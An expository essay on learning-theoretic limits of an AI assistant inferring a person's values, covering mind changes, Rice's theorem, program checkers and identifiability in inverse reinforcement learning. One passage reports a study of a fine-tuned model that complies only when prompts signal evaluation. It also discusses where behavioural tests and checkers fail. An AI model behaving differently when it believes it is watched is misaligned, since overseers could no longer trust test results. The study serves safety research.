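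If the learner has to be a program, there must also be a program that takes the index of any set in the class and outputs a complete definite tell-tale for it. *On the Complexity of Conclusive Update* (2013) credits this version of the theorem to Mukouchi (1992) and to Lange and Zeugmann (1992). Angluin's theorem doesn't require the program to signal that its list is complete, but here the learner must confirm that its data include the whole tell-tale before it announces anything.

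Suppose the assistant knows that the person has exactly three objections. Each set in this class is its own definite tell-tale, since no other set of three acts contains the same three. After she objects to acts 3 and 7, the assistant cannot yet announce a set. When she also objects to act 12, it can announce {3, 7, 12} with certainty. This class is infinite, like the class of all finite sets, but no set in it contains another.

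This property is necessary for finite identification in any class. If *L* lies inside a larger candidate, all the evidence that *L* can produce also fits the larger candidate. But the property isn't always sufficient. The person who objects to every act except one is a counterexample. No set in her class contains another, since "all but act 3" includes act 7, which "all but act 7" leaves out. Yet the assistant never has a certificate, because after any finite number of objections, infinitely many acts could still be the exception.

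In this case, a learner with labelled data could tell that it had converged as soon as it saw the label "fine", because that label identifies the exception. Labels also let a learner tell that it has converged whenever the class contains finitely many sets. Each rival to the true set differs from it on some act, and the label for that act eventually arrives and rules the rival out. Because there are finitely many rivals, the learner eventually eliminates them all.

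Even a rather poor learner can succeed where definite tell-tales exist. Baccini and colleagues study *minimal revision*, a method that ranks the possibilities by plausibility and changes the ranking as little as it can. After each observation, it moves the most plausible possibilities that fit the observation to the front and leaves the rest in their old order. Suppose a person objects to act 1 only, to act 2 only, or to both. To be able to identify "only act 1" and "only act 2", the method has to start with each of them ranked above "both". But then, if the person objects to both, an objection to act 1 brings "only act 1" to the front, an objection to act 2 brings "only act 2" to the front, and "both" never gets there. The method in effect loses the earlier observation. On a finitely identifiable class, though, it always reaches the correct answer if it starts with all the possibilities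 ranked equally. It then keeps every possibility that still fits in front until the evidence leaves only one.

The assistant's certainty is justified only if its assumptions are true. If the person assumed to have three objections actually has four, the assistant will announce a wrong set as soon as it has heard three. It will also get the set wrong if she once says "act 70" when she means act 7.

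### A limited number of mind changes

Finite identification allows no mind changes, identification in the limit allows any finite number, and an intermediate standard allows at most *n*. Moving from no conjecture to a first one doesn't count as a mind change. If an assistant is guaranteed to converge to the correct values within *n* mind changes, and its log shows that it has already made *n*, its current conjecture must be correct and final. Some work on inverse reinforcement learning similarly limits the number of mistakes.

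Whether a class allows such a limit depends on how its sets overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a procedure that works it out by ranking the hypotheses:

1. Give rank 0 to every hypothesis that is verifiable against all the others, and remove these hypotheses.
2. Give rank 1 to every hypothesis that is verifiable against those that remain, and remove these as well.
3. Continue with ranks 2, 3 and so on, until no hypotheses remain or none of those that remain is verifiable.

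Some learner can identify the class with at most *n* mind changes exactly when this procedure removes every hypothesis and the highest rank is at most *n*. Finite identification is the case where every hypothesis has rank 0.

Suppose the assistant knows that the person has at most three objections. The sets of three acts get rank 0, because no other candidate contains them. Once they are removed, no other remaining candidate contains a set of two acts, so those sets get rank 1. Single acts then get rank 2, and the empty set gets rank 3. The theorem gives a limit of three mind changes, and the assistant can stay within it by conjecturing that the person's objections are exactly the ones it has heard so far.

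| Objections heard | Conjecture | Rank of the conjecture | Mind changes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no acts | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | only act 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 7 | only acts 3 and 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 12 | only acts 3, 7 and 12 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can be certain that it has converged only once the person voices a third objection. If she has only two, it reaches the right conjecture when she voices the second, but it still has one mind change left and can never rule out needing it. It can certify only that it will change its conjecture at most once more.

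The person can force any learner to change its mind at least three times. She stays silent until the learner conjectures "no acts", which it must eventually do in case she has no objections. She then objects to act 3 and waits for the conjecture "only act 3", objects to act 7 and waits for the learner to add it, and finally objects to act 12. The learner has to change its conjecture after each objection.

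The general theorem has a similar proof. Suppose *L* has rank *n*, with *n* at least 1. Because *L* wasn't verifiable at the previous stage, any finite evidence from *L* also fits some other set of rank *n* − 1 or higher. A person can present members of *L* until the learner conjectures it, then switch to presenting members of that other set, and repeat this until she reaches a set of rank 0. This forces at least *n* mind changes.

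A learner can stay within the limit by adopting a hypothesis as its conjecture only when that hypothesis outranks all the others that still fit the evidence. Otherwise it keeps its previous conjecture, if it has one. It replaces a conjecture only after the evidence has refuted it, and the replacement always has a lower rank, so it makes at most *n* replacements. The learner also reaches the target. If the target has rank *r*, it is verifiable against all the other hypotheses of rank *r* or higher, so the evidence eventually eliminates them and leaves the target ranked highest.

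Only hypotheses of rank 0 receive a certificate, because the evidence from any other hypothesis is always consistent with a rival too. So any class that needs at least one mind change contains a target about which the learner will never be certain. A limit on mind changes guarantees certainty only if the learner uses all the changes it allows.

Particle physics provides a class of infinite sets with a limit of this kind. Physicists infer conservation laws from the reactions they observe, and each set of laws permits certain reactions and forbids the rest. With *n* known particles, one can write a reaction as a list of *n* numbers, and the permitted reactions form a linear subspace (a line or plane through the origin, or its equivalent in more dimensions). The learner conjectures the smallest subspace that contains everything observed so far. Every mind change adds at least one dimension,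 so the learner changes its mind at most *n* times. The rank of a hypothesis equals its number of independent conservation laws. Only the hypothesis with no laws has rank 0, so observed reactions could establish with certainty that nothing is conserved but could never certify a conservation law.

### What a quiet log can hide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hypotheses of higher rank simpler. To keep to the lowest possible limit on mind changes, a learner must adopt a hypothesis only when it is the uniquely simplest one that fits the evidence. An assistant that guesses ahead of the evidence may need extra mind changes. Suppose it has heard a user object to acts 3 and 7, and it moves from "only act 3" to {3, 7, 12} because people who mind the first two usually mind act 12. If she then stays silent, it must eventually retreat to {3, 7}, and if she later objects to act 20, it must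 move to {3, 7, 20}. Counting the change from "no acts" to "only act 3", it has made four mind changes where three would have been enough.

The learner that needs the fewest mind changes sometimes has to withhold a conjecture. Luo and Schulte give an example with patterns for strings of digits. The pattern 1*x* covers every string that consists of a 1 followed by at least one more digit, *x*0 covers those with at least one digit before a final 0, and *x* covers every string with at least one digit. After the string 10, both 1*x* and *x*0 are reasonable guesses. An algorithm Angluin published in 1980 picks one. If it picks 1*x*, the string 00 forces it to change to *x*0, and the string 11 forces a second change to *x*. Luo and Schulte's learner makes no conjecture after 10, conjectures *x*0 after 00 and changes to *x* after 11, so it needs only one mind change.

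It achieves this stability by giving no answer for a while. The number of revisions in a log therefore depends on how readily the learner guesses as well as on the evidence, so two assistants working for the same person can have quite different logs. A year without revisions could mean that an assistant has found the right answer, or that it is still waiting for evidence that distinguishes between two equally simple hypotheses.

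For some classes, the learner can set a finite limit on its mind changes only after it has seen some evidence. Suppose act *n* is spending *n* dollars without asking, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the person objects to every amount from some threshold upwards. The assistant conjectures that the threshold is the smallest amount she has objected to. Before her first objection, the number of future mind changes has no upper limit. If that objection concerns $40, the threshold is at most $40, so at most 39 mind changes remain. Luo and Schulte analyse a class of this shape and express its limit with an infinite ordinal, a kind of number that lets the learner put off naming a finite limit until it has received some evidence.

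The assistant still gets a certificate only if she objects to spending $1. If her threshold is $25, her objections alone will never rule out a threshold of $24. If the assistant also received labels for acceptable amounts, a "fine" for $24 and an "objectionable" for $25 would settle the question.

For the class of all finite sets, even a postponed limit on mind changes is impossible. Every finite set lies inside infinitely many others, so the ranking procedure removes nothing at its first step. Luo and Schulte show that no ordinal limit exists for this class, although it is one of the easiest to identify in the limit. After objections 3 and 7, or any others, the assistant can't give an upper limit on how many mind changes are still ahead.

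### Questions that a machine settles in *k* changes

Some of Putnam's trial-and-error machines also have a limit on how often they change their answer. A property *P* is a *k-trial predicate* if, for every number *n*, such a machine eventually settles on the correct answer about whether *n* has *P*, and changes its answer at most *k* times. The halting set *K*, for example, is a 1-trial predicate.

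Putnam proves in Theorem 2 that a property is a *k*-trial predicate for some *k* exactly when one can build it from recursively enumerable properties with "and", "or" and "not". A property is *recursively enumerable* if some program halts on exactly the numbers that have it. *K* is an example.

Suppose that each act starts two programs on a person's computer. One deletes a draft of hers if it ever finishes, and the other saves a copy of the draft somewhere safe if it ever finishes. She objects to acts that would delete a draft without ever producing a copy. "The deletion finishes" and "the copying finishes" are both recursively enumerable. A machine can start with the output "no objection", switch to "objection" if the deletion finishes before the copying does, and switch back if the copying finishes later, so it changes its output at most twice. Once the copying has finished, the output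 is certain to be right. If the deletion has finished and the copying is still running, the output may already be right, but in general the machine cannot establish this.

The same method proves one half of the theorem. Given a property built from *m* recursively enumerable ones, the machine runs the *m* programs side by side and computes its first answer as if none of them will ever halt. Whenever one halts, the machine recomputes its answer. Each program halts at most once, so the answer changes at most *m* times.

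In the other direction, suppose that a machine settles *P* with at most *k* changes. Then *n* has *P* exactly when, for some *i* from 0 to *k*, the machine changes its answer at least *i* times but not *i* + 1 times, and its answer after the *i*th change is yes. (For *i* = 0, this is the machine's first answer.) We can confirm that a machine has made at least a given number of changes, and what it answered after them, by running it for long enough. Conditions that can be confirmed this way are recursively enumerable, and *P* is a combination of finitely many of them.

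Some trial-and-error predicates are not *k*-trial for any *k*. For example, let *P* hold of *n* if *n* codes a finite list of programs and an odd number of them halt. A machine can run the programs and count how many have halted, changing its answer at most once per program. But no single limit works for all lists. Suppose some machine never needed more than *k* changes. Since programs can refer to their own code, there is a list of *k* + 1 programs that each simulate this machine on their own list. All of them run until the machine answers "even", which it must eventually do if none halts. One program then halts, which makes "odd" correct. When the machine changes its answer to "odd", another program halts, and so on. The machine must change its answer *k* + 1 times, which contradicts the assumption.

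### Knowing how long to wait

Limiting how many times a learner changes its answer does not limit when the last change can come. The machine for *K* changes its answer at most once, but that change may come after ten steps or ten billion years. If one could compute in advance when the changes would be over, trial and error would offer nothing beyond ordinary computation.

Let *f*(*n*, *s*) be the machine's answer about *n* after *s* steps, and suppose that there is a computable function *g* such that the answer about *n* never changes after step *g*(*n*). (Putnam calls a point after which the answers stay the same a "modulus of convergence".) An ordinary program can then decide *P* by calculating *g*(*n*), running the machine for that many steps, and outputting *f*(*n*, *g*(*n*)). This program always halts with the correct answer, so *P* is recursive. The argument still holds if *g*(*n*)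 overestimates the step of the last change by any amount.

So no computable function gives a safe waiting time for *K*. For any such formula, whether 2ⁿ steps or something that grows far faster, some program *n* halts on input *n* only after more steps than the formula allows. An assistant that has to judge whether programs will finish can't choose a waiting time in advance that is long enough for every program.

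Conversely, if *P* is recursive, some machine for it has a computable waiting time, because the machine can run the decision program and give its answer without ever revising it. But other machines for the same property may lack one. For example, a machine could answer yes at every step except the step, if any, at which program *n* halts on input *n*, when it answers no. Its final answer is yes for every *n*, so the property it settles is trivial, but computing a safe waiting time for this machine would solve the halting problem. If we can't tell from a machine's log when its last revision will come, the cause may therefore be the machine's design rather than the question it is answering.

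The assistant would need an assumption about the person to have a safe waiting time. If she has finitely many objections and voices all of them within the first year, the assistant can wait until the year is over and announce exactly the set it has heard. Without this assumption, it couldn't finitely identify the class of all finite sets. A weaker assumption would also be enough: as long as she has objections left to voice, she never goes more than 200 days without voicing a new one. Then an assistant that has heard objections only to acts 3 and 7 can conclude, after 201 days without a new one, that she doesn't object to act 12.

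## What it would mean to know that one has converged

Suppose a person objects to acts 3 and 7 and to nothing else, and has voiced both objections. The assistant conjectures exactly the acts it has heard, so it now holds the right set and will never change it. All it can assume about her is that she has finitely many objections, which means it has no certificate. Does it follow that it doesn't know it has converged? The argument that it does follow has two premises:

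1. A learner knows that it has converged only if its evidence and background assumptions rule out every possibility in which it hasn't.
2. After any finite number of objections, the assistant's evidence and assumptions leave open that she has another.

Gierasimczuk's *Knowing One's Limits* (2010) collects several remarks suggesting that a learner can converge without knowing it. Gold wrote that the learner "does not necessarily know when his guess is correct", and Peter Kugel wrote in 1986 that we "only think we know" the results of trial and error.

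Premise 2 is a theorem, since the class of finite sets isn't finitely identifiable. Premise 1 is a claim about the nature of knowledge, and philosophers have long disputed such claims. In 1896 William James contrasted absolutists, who hold that people can reach the truth and know infallibly when they have, with empiricists like himself, who hold that people may reach it without infallibly knowing when. In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte (2005) counts James among the forerunners of learning theory for this reason.

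### Four accounts of knowledge

The table applies four accounts of knowledge to the assistant's conjecture that *B* is {3, 7}.

| Account | What knowledge requires | Met after convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | evidence and assumptions that rule out every alternative | no |
| Stability | a true belief that no further true evidence would overturn | yes |
| Reliability | a true belief from a reliable method | yes, if reliability in the long run is enough |
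| Probability | a true belief with a high and justified probability | only with further assumptions |

**Certainty.** In Gierasimczuk's model, the learner starts with every set in the class as a possibility and rules out those that an observation contradicts. It knows whatever is true in all the possibilities that remain. She proves that a class is finitely identifiable exactly when this process always ends with only the true set left. On this account, premise 1 holds by definition and the argument succeeds. But what the assistant can know still depends on whose values it is learning. If the only candidates are the multiples of 6 and the even numbers, for example, it can come to know that the true set is the even numbers, but never that it is the multiples of 6.

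**Stability.** Plato's *Meno* compares true opinions to things that run away unless someone ties them down, and calls them knowledge once they are tied. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, explains how learning theorists read this tying down as convergence. Gierasimczuk makes the idea precise with a learner that ranks the candidates by plausibility and believes the most plausible one that still fits the evidence. For the finite sets, the ranking can put smaller sets ahead of larger ones, so {3, 7} is the most plausible remaining candidate once the person has objected to acts 3 and 7. Because true evidence can rule out only rivals of the true set, once the true set ranks first among the remaining candidates it stays first, whatever else she truthfully says and in whatever order.

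Some learners converge without meeting this condition. For example, an assistant might drop its conjecture for one step the first time a person voices the same objection ten times in a row. It would still identify every finite set, because the lapse happens at most once. But if she hasn't yet repeated an objection ten times in a row, true evidence could still make the assistant drop a correct conjecture, even if she never does repeat one that often.

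Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016) prove in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* that learners with a plausibility ranking can solve every problem that any learner can solve in the limit. So wherever identification in the limit is possible, some learner ends with a belief that counts as knowledge on the stability account. But the ranking can temporarily give the learner inconsistent beliefs. This happens with the person who objects to spending any amount from some threshold upwards. If her threshold is $40, her objections will always fit every lower threshold too, so the ranking must put $40 ahead of all lower thresholds. The same goes for every other amount, so higher thresholds always come first and no threshold is the most plausible. Before her first objection, the assistant therefore believes of every amount that her threshold is higher, and these beliefs can't all be true. Her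 first objection removes the contradiction. Baltag and colleagues accept such occasional inconsistency in exchange for a method that works for every solvable problem.

**Reliability.** The philosopher Kevin Kelly calls a method *logically reliable* if, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it settles on the right answer "no matter what observations the world provides". The assistant's method is reliable in this sense, but this doesn't guarantee that most of its answers are true, as people usually expect of a reliable method such as a good thermometer. At any step, the assistant is wrong about everyone who still has an objection to voice, and the model doesn't limit how many such people there are. Eric Martin and Daniel Osherson, whom Gierasimczuk quotes, say that a learner that converges acquires knowledge if one can sustain the reliability view, but that it needn't know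 that it knows.

**Probability.** Gold's model contains no probabilities, so a high probability for {3, 7} would have to come from an assumption about how long people with unvoiced objections tend to stay silent. Even then, evidence can't change the odds between two hypotheses that predict the same stream. In Lin's example, a demon always hides a white raven behind the observer. However many black ravens she sees, the odds between "all ravens are black" and "the demon is hiding a white one" don't change. Likewise, a person's silence can't change the odds between their having no objection and their having one they would never voice.

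### "And this is final"

The four accounts concern whether the assistant knows what *B* is. The argument was about whether it knows that it has *converged*, which looks harder to know. Suppose the assistant adds "and this is final" to every conjecture. After the first objection it outputs "only act 3, and this is final", which is false. From the second objection on, it outputs "only acts 3 and 7, and this is final", which is true. In general, the added claim is false at every step before the last mind change and true from then on, so the assistant is wrong about having converged only finitely often.

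For a learner with a plausibility ranking that succeeds on the whole class, the two claims are even more closely linked. True evidence will never dislodge a correct conjecture, so a correct conjecture is final. A final conjecture must also be correct, since otherwise the learner would fail. "I have converged" is therefore true at exactly the same steps as "*B* is the set I conjecture". If no further true evidence would overturn the conjecture, none would overturn the claim of finality either. If the assistant is not certain of the conjecture, it is not certain of convergence, for the same reason. So on every account here, an assistant that knows the set faces no extra barrier to knowing that it has converged.

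The words still aren't useful to anyone, because the assistant also used them when it was wrong. Someone who reads a single output can't tell from them whether it is right. James remarked that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer, and a signal given at every step wouldn't identify that answer either. Gierasimczuk makes the related point that the learner's knowledge is not introspective, because the learner can't tell the successful guess from the others.

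If the assistant claimed convergence only after a long period without revising its conjecture, it would usually make fewer false claims, but no waiting period rules them out. If it may make the claim only once and must never be wrong, the claim certifies convergence, and the assistant has to be a finite identifier. Claims of convergence, like conjectures, can therefore be either revocable or final.

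### What the guarantee permits in the meantime

Even someone who accepts the stability or reliability account might doubt that eventual success justifies anything the assistant does this year. An assistant could output random conjectures during its first thousand objections, start learning only afterwards, and still identify every class it could have identified without the delay. Rudolf Carnap raised this complaint in 1945 against Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, notes that it applies equally to Charles Peirce's older defence, which held that induction is justified because it must eventually correct its errors if one persists in it.

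Learning theorists reply that a method should meet the highest standard that any method can meet on the problem at hand, which is often higher than eventual success. Success by a deadline fixed in advance would be better, but for many problems no method can guarantee it. Lin places convergence with *stability* between these two standards, where stability means that once the method has the right answer, it never changes it.

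This standard constrains the assistant from the first objection onwards. Suppose the question is whether a person objects only to even-numbered acts, and the assistant answers no after hearing 20 objections, all to even-numbered acts. If she does object only to even-numbered acts, the assistant must eventually switch to yes, say after 80 objections. But another person might voice the same 80 objections and then object to act 7. For her, the early "no" was correct, and the assistant abandoned it. So a method that converges and is stable can never answer no before it hears an objection to an odd-numbered act.

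The standard also counts against guessing ahead. Suppose an assistant moves from {3, 7} to {3, 7, 12} without hearing an objection to act 12, and later retreats. If the person objects to exactly those three acts but is slow to mention act 12, the assistant has abandoned the truth. However, the standard does not address one part of Carnap's complaint. An assistant that gives no answer until it has heard a thousand objections abandons no truth by waiting, so it can be stable and convergent but useless for years.

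### Reading its own code

The argument so far has left out one source of information, the assistant's own program. Could the assistant read its code and prove that it will never change its conjecture again?

Suppose the assistant could prove that it will keep {3, 7} whatever she says next. Then it would keep {3, 7} even if she objected to act 12. It would be wrong forever about a person whose set is {3, 7, 12}, so it wouldn't identify the class of finite sets. The same holds for any class. If a learner can prove that its guess is final, either only one set in the class still fits its evidence, so it already has a certificate and doesn't need the proof, or it fails to identify some set in the class.

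The assistant can prove conditional claims from its code. Suppose the class contains the set of multiples of *k* for each positive integer *k*, and the assistant has heard 6, 18 and 60 and conjectures the multiples of 6. It can prove that it will keep this conjecture as long as she objects only to multiples of 6. It can also prove that at most two mind changes remain, because each one replaces the current number with a smaller divisor, and the longest possible sequences from 6 are 6, 3, 1 and 6, 2, 1. It can't prove from its code whether she will ever cause a mind change, because that depends on what she objects to.

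Sometimes the assistant is uncertain only about a computation. For example, it may know that she objects to exactly those programs that finish and delete a file. But a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it does this.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs on each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

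The proof uses the halting set *K*. Let *E* be a program that runs forever on every input without any output, and suppose that *E* lacks the property. Let *G* be a program that has it. For each *n*, let *M*ₙ be a program that first runs program *n* on input *n* and, if that run ends, does whatever *G* does.

- If *n* is in *K*, then that run ends and *M*ₙ behaves exactly like *G*, so it has the property.
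- If *n* isn't in *K*, then *M*ₙ never gets past the first stage. It behaves exactly like *E*, so it lacks the property.

A checker for the property would therefore decide membership in *K*, which is impossible. (If *E* has the property, the same proof works with a *G* that lacks it.)

Whether a learner ever changes its conjecture depends only on its outputs, so by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every learner. Proofs are still possible for particular learners, such as the assistant that always answers "nothing". An assistant that inspects itself has only one program to examine, so the theorem does not rule out such a proof.

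For some individual programs, though, a given method of proof does fail. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, constructs one. A gatekeeper reads programs, decides which may run, and must back each decision with evidence that a machine can check. One of its rules is that programs must never perform a certain operation. For any sound system of such evidence, one can write a program that searches the system for evidence of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and perform the operation, so the evidence would be false. A sound system contains no false evidence, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. The program is therefore safe, but the system can't certify it.

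If we replace the forbidden operation with a mind change, we get a learner that never changes its conjecture but can't prove this in its own system. Anyone who trusts the system can conclude from the reasoning above that the learner won't change its mind. The learner can't reach that conclusion inside the system, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

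### What checkers and tests can establish

Pérez-Acle also works out which rules about a program's behaviour can be confirmed from evidence. A machine can confirm compliance for every program that follows a rule only if, for each one, some finite record of what it does is enough to establish compliance. A finite record can show that a program has changed its conjecture three times but not that it will never change it again, although running the program will expose any later change. If the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, evidence can't confirm compliance for every program that complies, or violation for every program that doesn't. In one of his examples, a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unproved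 when he wrote.

These results assume programs with no limit on time or memory. A time limit makes the rule decidable, since one can run the program for *T* steps and watch. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than that on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A machine with *m* bits of memory can pass through 2ᵐ states before it repeats one, so a memory limit helps little in the worst case.

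A checker would rarely meet such a program among randomly generated ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test of eight steps missed 30.2%, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The difficult programs are mostly ones designed to be difficult. This is somewhat reassuring, but random instructions are a poor stand-in for a trained assistant, and a learner's late mind changes can come from late evidence as well as from unusual code.

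Evaluators of language models mostly test behaviour rather than try to prove anything about the program. For example, they might give a copy of the assistant a thousand invented objections and watch whether its conjecture changes. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that comply only when there are signs that someone is testing them. If the range of possible systems includes these, a finite test can't distinguish them from systems that always comply. To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. It complied perfectly when prompts carried explicit signs of evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when they conveyed the same intent without those signs. This one constructed example doesn't establish how common such systems are, and tests can still reveal real failures and measure compliance under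 the tested conditions. Santos-Grueiro's evaluator is limited by what it can observe, unlike Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, which can read the whole program but is limited by computation.

### Building a system that one can check

Designers can restrict themselves to designs they know how to check instead of certifying every possible program. Melo and colleagues took this approach in 2025. As Gumbau Mezquita describes their position, if an AI system has a finite architecture that is guaranteed to halt, one can in principle check everything it could do, and the undecidability results no longer apply. Pérez-Acle's results for finite models agree, and he exactly classified all 2,744 models with three states.

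Engineers already use restricted designs. The eBPF verifier, which screens programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. Among Pérez-Acle's finite models, a simple rule that admitted only those without the forbidden operation let in no unsafe models, but it admitted just 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

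Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system isn't enough for an AI that rewrites itself, because its next version could be any finite system. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure, so no method can prove every guarantee that holds for all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting itself, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate. Rice's theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A system that alternates every night between two harmless programs never stops changing, yet we can easily prove that it stays harmless. His objection is much stronger against systems that may rewrite themselves in any way they like than against systems whose designers allow only changes that they can check.

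A value learner can learn without rewriting itself. When the assistant moves from the multiples of 6 to the even numbers, it changes a stored number and runs the same program. Its designers can prove in advance that this program halts after every objection and identifies every set of multiples in the limit, which is what Kelly calls reliability. The proof applies to every person whose objections form such a set, but it can't show that the assistant's user is one of them.

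## Inverse reinforcement learning and preference inference as learning in the limit

Gold's framework also covers learners that infer a reward function from behaviour, or a preference ranking from choices, once we specify what corresponds to each part of it.

| Role | Objections | Inverse reinforcement learning | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stream | acts the person objects to | what she does in each state, in one or more tasks | which of two options she picks |
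| Conjecture | a set of acts | a reward function | a ranking of the options |
| Target | *B* | all reward functions equivalent to hers | her ranking |
| Success | the right set, permanently | a reward function in the right class, or ever closer to it | rankings ever closer to hers |

Both new kinds of data resemble positive data. If a person who makes no errors takes some action, that action is among her best options, but others may have been just as good. If she picks tea over coffee, she likes tea at least as much as coffee and may like them equally.

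### Why the target is a class of rewards

A learner's conjectures depend only on its data. If two people have different reward functions but behave identically, a learner that settles on the right function for one settles on the wrong one for the other. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *behavioural model*. If this rule produces the same behaviour from two reward functions, even unlimited data can't distinguish them.

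Some of these differences don't matter. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of four states with rewards of either 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second, which changes only the units and the zero point. They call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if both have the same optimal policies in every environment. For rewards that depend only on the state, this happens exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A learner that infers any reward function equivalent to the person's can predict their behaviour in every environment, so it should count as correct.

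Other differences matter because they would show up in some environment where the learner hasn't yet watched the person. Amin and Singh distinguish these two kinds of ambiguity. Watching the person in more environments can remove only the second kind.

One reward function is a special nuisance. Suppose that *R* depends only on the state, that *P*π contains the transition probabilities when the person follows policy π, and that *P*ₐ contains those for action *a*. Ng and Russell proved that π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

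(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 in every component.

The expression (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* lists the long-run value of each state under π. The condition therefore requires that the action π chooses in each state leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. If *R* is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition holds for every policy. A person with no preferences could do anything, so no behaviour refutes the conjecture that she has none, however many environments the learner watches her in. Similarly, when the learner heard only objections, nothing it heard could refute the conjecture "She objects to every act".

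Moving the zero reward to the end of the learner's list doesn't fully solve this, because a person with no preferences might by chance behave exactly like someone who has them. A learner guaranteed to identify the indifferent person would get the other one wrong. Amin and Singh therefore let the learner output anything when the true reward is constant, and require it to succeed in all other cases. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule produces a single answer, but the data are no evidence that the person's own reward function has that property.

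### Two rewards, one policy

Suppose a person has an open invitation. She can reply at once, or check her calendar and then reply. Here are two candidate reward functions for her, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| State and action | Leads to | "Chore" reward | "Hobby" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation open: reply at once | finished | 4 | 4 |
| Invitation open: check the calendar | calendar checked | −1 | 8 |
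| Calendar checked: reply | finished | 10 | 0 |

Under the chore reward, she slightly dislikes checking her calendar but does it to give a better reply, so checking first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Under the hobby reward, she loves checking her calendar and doesn't care about the reply, so checking first is worth 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8. Under both rewards, replying at once is worth only 4. An assistant that has watched her answer a thousand invitations will have the right policy but no way to tell which of the two rewards is hers.

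*Potential shaping* turns the chore reward into the hobby reward. It assigns each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*. In the example, "calendar checked" has potential 10 and the other two states have potential 0. Along any course of action, the potential added at each step is subtracted at the next, so shaping changes the total discounted reward only by −Φ of the starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the environment.

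Suppose the calendar service breaks down, and trying to open it takes so long that the invitation lapses. Checking then leads straight to "finished". With the chore reward, the assistant values checking at −1 and replying at 4, so it replies at once. With the hobby reward, it values checking at 8 and replying at 4, so it tries to open the calendar and loses the invitation. Its policy may have been correct and unchanged for years before the breakdown.

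This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which attaches the extra 9 points to the move into "calendar checked". That move doesn't happen during the outage. The assistant in the example attached the points to the action instead. While the calendar worked, the action and the move always happened together, so the assistant couldn't tell from its data which of them the points belonged to. Changing the discount factor can reveal the same difference. At γ = 0.3, checking first is worth −1 + 0.3 × 10 = 2 under the chore reward but 8 under the hobby reward.

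### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much one environment leaves open. Their person is somewhat random: she takes every action with some probability, and better actions with higher probability. A known number λ measures the randomness. (This also deals with the zero reward, which would now make her choose among all actions equally often.) Suppose the learner has watched for so long that it knows her policy π perfectly. Then for any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the reward

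*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)

produces exactly this policy, where the sum runs over the next states *s′*. There are no other rewards that do. The function *v* turns out to be the long-run value of each state to her, and her behaviour in one environment contains no information about it.

Counting parameters makes it plausible that a policy does not determine a unique reward function. With 50 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 200 numbers. The policy supplies only 150 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 50 numbers undetermined, one per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this ambiguity to the model rather than to any particular estimator. It describes two conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that each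 select a single candidate. The selected reward function is the person's own only if hers satisfies the convention.

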